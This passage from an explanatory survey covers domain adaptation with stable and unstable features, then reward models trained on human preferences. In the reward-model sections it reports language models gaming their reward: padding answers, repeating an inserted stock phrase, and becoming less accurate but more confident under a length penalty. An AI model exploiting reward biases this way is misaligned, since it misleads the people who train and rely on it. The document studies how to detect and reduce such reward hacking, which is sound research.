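The source of the pseudo-labels matters most. A network that relies on color produces wrong pseudo-labels when the relationship between color and label reverses, and retraining on them reinforces the mistake. IRM's pseudo-labels come mostly from shape, so even ordinary retraining gained nearly as much as SFB when color was a strong signal in either direction. SFB's advantage was clearest when color carried no information, where ordinary retraining lost about six points and SFB lost almost nothing.

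SFB used no test labels to adapt, but the researchers did use them to choose training settings on Colored MNIST, as is standard for that dataset. They also set the dependence penalty to zero because they knew that shape and color were independent given the label. A developer with a new problem would have neither the test labels nor this knowledge.

The PACS results are better evidence for practical use, because the researchers chose settings using only the training domains and had no reason to believe that the independence assumption held. Adaptation improved accuracy by two to three points in every domain. ACTIR, which was used here without labels from the test domain, was still more accurate than SFB on paintings (82.5% versus 80.4%).

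On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from five hospitals, all the properly tuned methods tied. Lowering the learning rate and stopping training earlier improved ERM and IRM by about 20 points, far more than any difference between the methods. Eastwood and colleagues argue that SFB should help only where enforcing stability improves on ERM, which it did not do here.

### When an assumption fails

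Without the independence assumption, unlabeled data may not determine how the unstable feature relates to the label. Suppose half of the plants in a field get sun and half get water, independently. One species thrives only with both, and another thrives only with sun and no water. For both species, a plant in the sun has a 50% chance of thriving and a plant in the shade has none. Sun is stable and informative, and the unlabeled data are the same for both species, but water helps one and harms the other. Eastwood and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that the assumption cannot simply be dropped.

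A violation can also make SFB worse than using the stable feature alone. Suppose color is unrelated to the label in the test domain but affects the shape feature that the network extracts, so that shape and color agree 70% of the time. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time. Among inputs with color 1, 60% get a positive pseudo-label, and the correction turns this into an estimated 90% chance that Y=1. The combined classifier would follow color whenever color and shape conflict, so its accuracy would be 50%, compared with 75% for shape alone. Detecting the problem would take a small labeled sample, because it doesn't show up in the unlabeled data.

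SFB did well on the second synthetic dataset even though the two recorded features are not independent given the label. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that a weaker condition might be enough, but there is also a simpler explanation. The second feature is unrelated to the first, and therefore to any pseudo-labels based on the first, so SFB could not have exceeded 75% accuracy by using the two features as recorded. The network must have computed a new feature from both, such as whether they differ. That feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in the test domain and is independent of the first feature given the label. The result therefore shows that a network can sometimes find a feature that meets the independence assumption, but not that SFB works without it.

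If the stable feature is uninformative, the pseudo-labels are no better than chance, so ε₀ + ε₁ equals 1 and the correction divides by zero. If the feature is less stable than the developer believes, the correction is too weak or too strong. For example, if shape agreed with the label only 60% of the time in the test domain, SFB would estimate a 34% chance that Y=1 given color 1, instead of 10%.

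Stability more often fails because class frequencies change. Suppose 80% of the test labels are 1, but within each class, shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time and color 10% of the time. When both features are 1, the true probability that Y=1 is 57%, but SFB would estimate 10%.

### Methods that need different assumptions

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, address changing class frequencies by assuming that P(X_S|Y) is fixed instead of P(Y|X_S). Their method, BAG, uses the combination rule

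logit P(Y=1|X_S,X_U) = logit P(Y=1|X_U) + log( P(X_S|Y=1) / P(X_S|Y=0) )

The last term measures how much more common the value of X_S is in one class than in the other, so it does not depend on the class frequencies. The pseudo-labels' accuracy within each class also stays the same, so BAG can measure it in the training domains. With exact probabilities, this approach gives the correct 57% in the last example. However, it would fail for a feature such as age in the earlier hospital example, where P(Y|X_S) is fixed but P(X_S|Y) is not.

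BAG can also use unstable features when the stable ones are weak. It trains a separate predictor for each training domain, uses the unstable features to estimate which domain a new input most resembles, and weights the predictors accordingly. This could help if a new domain resembles some of the old ones, but it cannot account for a reversal that occurs in none of them.

BAG had higher average accuracy than SFB on PACS (83.4% vs. 81.2%) and on two collections of images in different styles, Office-Home (72.0% vs. 69.6%) and DomainNet (44.8% vs. 43.5%). It led the best other method, GMDG, by 1.9 points on PACS but by only 0.3 on Office-Home and 0.2 on DomainNet. Li and colleagues acknowledge that separating stable from unstable features depends on properties of the data that are hard to verify, and they recommend testing whether the learned features are independent.

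*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* allows the label's equation to change between domains. It relies on an effect of the label whose average, given the label and certain other features, is the same in every domain. Suppose that, among patients of a given age, a blood measurement averages 10 in those with a disease and 4 in those without it. If patients of that age average 7 at a new hospital, and p is the fraction who have the disease, then 10p + 4(1 − p) = 7. Solving for p shows that half of them have the disease, and the calculation doesn't require knowing why the disease became more or less common at that age.

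With more than two classes, the exact method needs one fewer such effect than the number of classes. In simulations with two classes, where the label's relationship with its causes changed sharply, the method was about 95% accurate, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. It also beat every baseline on data from the light tunnel. The method selects effects by comparing the training domains, so it can still select one that changes later.

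*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* lets the label's relationships with both its causes and its effects change at once. But it assumes that each changing distribution is a mixture of a limited set of components, and that only their proportions differ between domains.

*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) describes a more cautious method. It uses unlabeled test inputs to reduce a trained model's reliance on non-causal features, and does not try to learn how those features relate to the label in the new domain. A method that removed color completely would reach 75% accuracy in the two-bit test domain, compared with SFB's 90%. It would still reach 75% in the example where color distorts the perceived shape and SFB falls to 50%.

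## Does the idea help language models and reward models?

Developers who train language models on human preferences also have to deal with unstable features. In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

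P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly.

A reward model is a classifier whose input is a pair of answers. The comparisons it learns from are one domain, and the answers of a language model trained to get high scores from it are another. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference in how well the reward model predicts preferences in the two domains.

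### How length becomes unstable

Suppose people prefer the more informative of two answers 90% of the time, whatever their lengths. If the longer answer is more informative in 80% of the training comparisons, people prefer the longer answer 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. A reward model can then lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores. Once a language model learns to pad its answers, the longer answer may be more informative in only 30% of pairs.

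| | Training comparisons | After the language model learns to pad |
|---|---|---|
| P(preferred \| more informative) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(preferred \| longer) | 0.74 | 0.34 |

Length is an unstable feature, unlike informativeness. It becomes misleading because another model exploits it, much as drivers might choose a different car color to lower their insurance premium. The colors in Colored MNIST become misleading without being exploited in this way.

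The full text of both answers can still be a stable feature. If the same people judge by the same standards, the probability that they prefer one given text to another doesn't change, so this is covariate shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it that way and retrains the reward model as the language model changes, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current language model is likely to write. The method beat standard ones on summarization and chatbot tasks, but reweighting can't help with kinds of answers that never appeared in the original comparisons.

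Reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 between length and score for two such models on a standard benchmark. These correlations don't show that the models are wrong, since longer answers may be better.

### Counterfactual invariance for text

Several methods for reward models build on Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be something that should not affect a classifier f, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z. The classifier is counterfactually invariant to Z if

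f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For example, a classifier that detects positive reviews should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". This requirement applies to each text separately, whereas stability compares distributions across domains. A learner can therefore try to meet this requirement with data from one domain, as long as the data include Z.

We rarely observe both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues work out what pattern such a classifier's predictions would show in ordinary data. As in Wang and Veitch's later work, that pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

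A film's star rating causes the text of the review, because the reviewer writes to explain the rating. Suppose Z is the film's genre, and fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror. An ideal classifier would predict higher ratings for romantic comedies on average, so forcing its predictions to have the same distribution in both genres would be a mistake. But among reviews with the same rating, its predictions should not depend on genre, so the right penalty compares genres within each rating.

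The text causes the label when the task is to predict whether readers will find a review helpful, as in Wang and Veitch's example. If Z is the review's sentiment, the right penalty is the marginal one, which compares all positive reviews with all negative ones. Comparing only the helpful reviews would be misleading if book buyers are both more upbeat and quicker to vote "helpful", because many positive reviews would then owe their votes to generous readers and might be less well written. (If the link between Z and the label comes from how someone selected the data, the within-class penalty can be right again.)

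These penalties resemble marginal and class-conditional invariance, with Z in place of the domain E. Veitch and colleagues warn against treating Z and E as the same. For example, Z might be a review's sentiment while E is the website it came from. We have no reason to want predictions that ignore every effect of the website.

They tested both penalties on Amazon reviews, using the language model BERT. Sentiment matched the label 30% of the time in the training data and up to 80% of the time in the test sets. When it matched 80% of the time, an ordinary classifier for helpfulness did worse than chance. The penalty that matched the causal direction gave the best accuracy in the new domains but slightly reduced accuracy in the original one. The wrong penalty could do harm. When the label caused the text, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative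 adjectives. The researchers controlled how the link with sentiment changed, so these tests don't measure how often it changes in practice.

Counterfactual invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, which helps readers everywhere, but a classifier that is invariant to sentiment can't use any detail that enthusiasm produced. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge whether such a link is spurious for a particular use.

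### Penalizing a named feature

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies these penalties to reward models. The method groups answers by a chosen feature, such as length, and penalizes differences in reward distribution between the groups. One version compares all answers together to encourage marginal invariance to the feature, while the other compares preferred and rejected answers separately to encourage class-conditional invariance.

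In one experiment, researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of questions. The marginal penalty reduced that share to 62.64%, and the class-conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

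The difference may arise because the researchers added the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the label caused this part of the text. A reward model that always scored the preferred answer higher would give high scores to 80% of answers with the phrase and 20% of answers without it. The marginal penalty would penalize this model, but the class-conditional penalty would not. In ordinary preference data, people read the answers before choosing, so the marginal penalty may fit better.

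Neither penalty was consistently better in another experiment, which classified reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table shows accuracy on test reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts per dataset.

| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Class-conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
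| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

### Methods that don't need a list of bad features

A penalty on length does nothing about a feature that nobody thought to name. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the good features instead. Their method, Crome, asks a language model to list what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite answers so that they are better or worse in one of these respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also sees pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question, which count as ties because neither answer is relevant. For a tie, the loss is

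−½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when d is zero. This doesn't enforce any of the three statistical requirements directly. It is closer to teaching counterfactual invariance by example.

With one base model, Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. Crome also did best on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that preserve an answer's meaning. But rewording still cut its accuracy by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for the earlier method, so much of its lead on reworded answers came from being more accurate before the rewording.

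In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the features inside the network. Their method, CausalRM, splits the representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. It uses gradient reversal, the technique from domain-adversarial training, to remove information about preferences from the non-causal part. The stated goal is a reward independent of the non-causal factors, which is marginal invariance.

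To test CausalRM, researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. Training on the altered data instead of unaltered data lowered test accuracy by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. On dialogue data from other sources, without the added phrase, CausalRM was 62.3% accurate and the best competitor was 60.7% accurate.

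It's unclear why CausalRM ignores the phrase. The phrase predicts preferences in training, so the objective encourages the network to put it in the causal part, which is supposed to keep whatever predicts the label. A penalty on the total information in the causal part might remove weak signals, but this signal was strong. Inputs and labels from a single source can't determine which features are stable without further assumptions, as Lin and colleagues proved for pooled data.

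### A test with two defined domains

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the definition of stability used for other classifiers. It specifies a training distribution and a second distribution in which the unstable features' correlation with the label reverses. In one task, a language model recommends one of two hotels. The better hotel depends on price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term. Seven other fields, such as the building's age, correlate with better hotels in training and worse ones in the test.

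They train the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and add ties in which only the seven misleading fields differ. A tie changes nothing if the model's implied scores for its two hotels are already equal, so they choose the ties whose scores differ most. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy in the reversed domain was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. In a second task, where the number of emojis was the misleading feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

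These results show that training can reduce a model's reliance on a known unstable feature. The method requires changing that feature without changing the answer's quality, which is easy for emojis and fields in a hotel profile but harder for flattery or length.

### When "spurious" is only a judgment

Outside such constructed tests, none of these four studies measures whether P(preferred|feature) changes between domains. Wang and colleagues choose the features to penalize and note that "true" causality in their paper means what the user believes to be true. Srivastava and colleagues explicitly assume that the link between the good attributes and the reward stays the same when the labelers or the source of answers change. They don't test this assumption, and a language model decides which attributes count as good. Yang and colleagues test on data from other sources, but higher accuracy there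 doesn't show which features were unstable.

Calling length "spurious" in these studies is therefore a judgment about what people ought to prefer. That judgment may be sensible, but some people do want longer answers. Testing whether length is spurious would require preference comparisons from several domains, such as different groups of labelers or successive versions of a language model. The word "stable" can also mislead. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses it for features that don't flip a preference when someone rewords an answer, a definition that involves no comparison of domains.

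The missing domain matters in practice. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model with a length penalty. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Without the penalty, neither accuracy nor confidence changed. The penalty had shifted the training pressure from length to another feature that the reward model favored.

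Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed set of comparisons can give identical results for a successful correction, a shift to another bad feature and an overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Evaluators can tell these outcomes apart by testing on answers from the language models trained before and after the correction, while also tracking other features. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without introducing another.

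### Asking a language model what stays the same

Lopez-Paz, who argues that invariance is a better guide to truth than probability, proposed a way to look for it without retraining a model. His November 2026 paper *Against All Likelihood* describes these steps:

1. Ask the language model which perspectives or irrelevant factors might change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question from each of these perspectives.
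3. Ask it what is invariant across the answers, and keep only that.

A model asked about a patient's symptoms might answer from the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. If the three answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. An optional last step trains the model on the result. The existing technique self-consistency takes a majority vote among repeated answers to the same prompt. This proposal instead changes the prompt and compares the reasoning as well as the conclusions.

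Lopez-Paz thinks this might work better than IRM because a written explanation can reveal which feature a model used. A classifier outputs only the label "waterbird", but a language model's explanation might mention the water in the background. This helps only if the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

The paper calls the procedure a sketch and reports no experiments with it, so there is no evidence yet that it makes answers more accurate. The procedure also doesn't test stability, because the perspectives are prompts to one model, not separate sources of data, and there are no labels to show whether P(Y|feature) is the same in each. If the training text repeats a false statement often enough, the model may give the same wrong answer from every perspective. Lopez-Paz acknowledges this and suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments to expose errors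 found throughout the training corpus. Too many perspectives can also leave an answer with almost no content.
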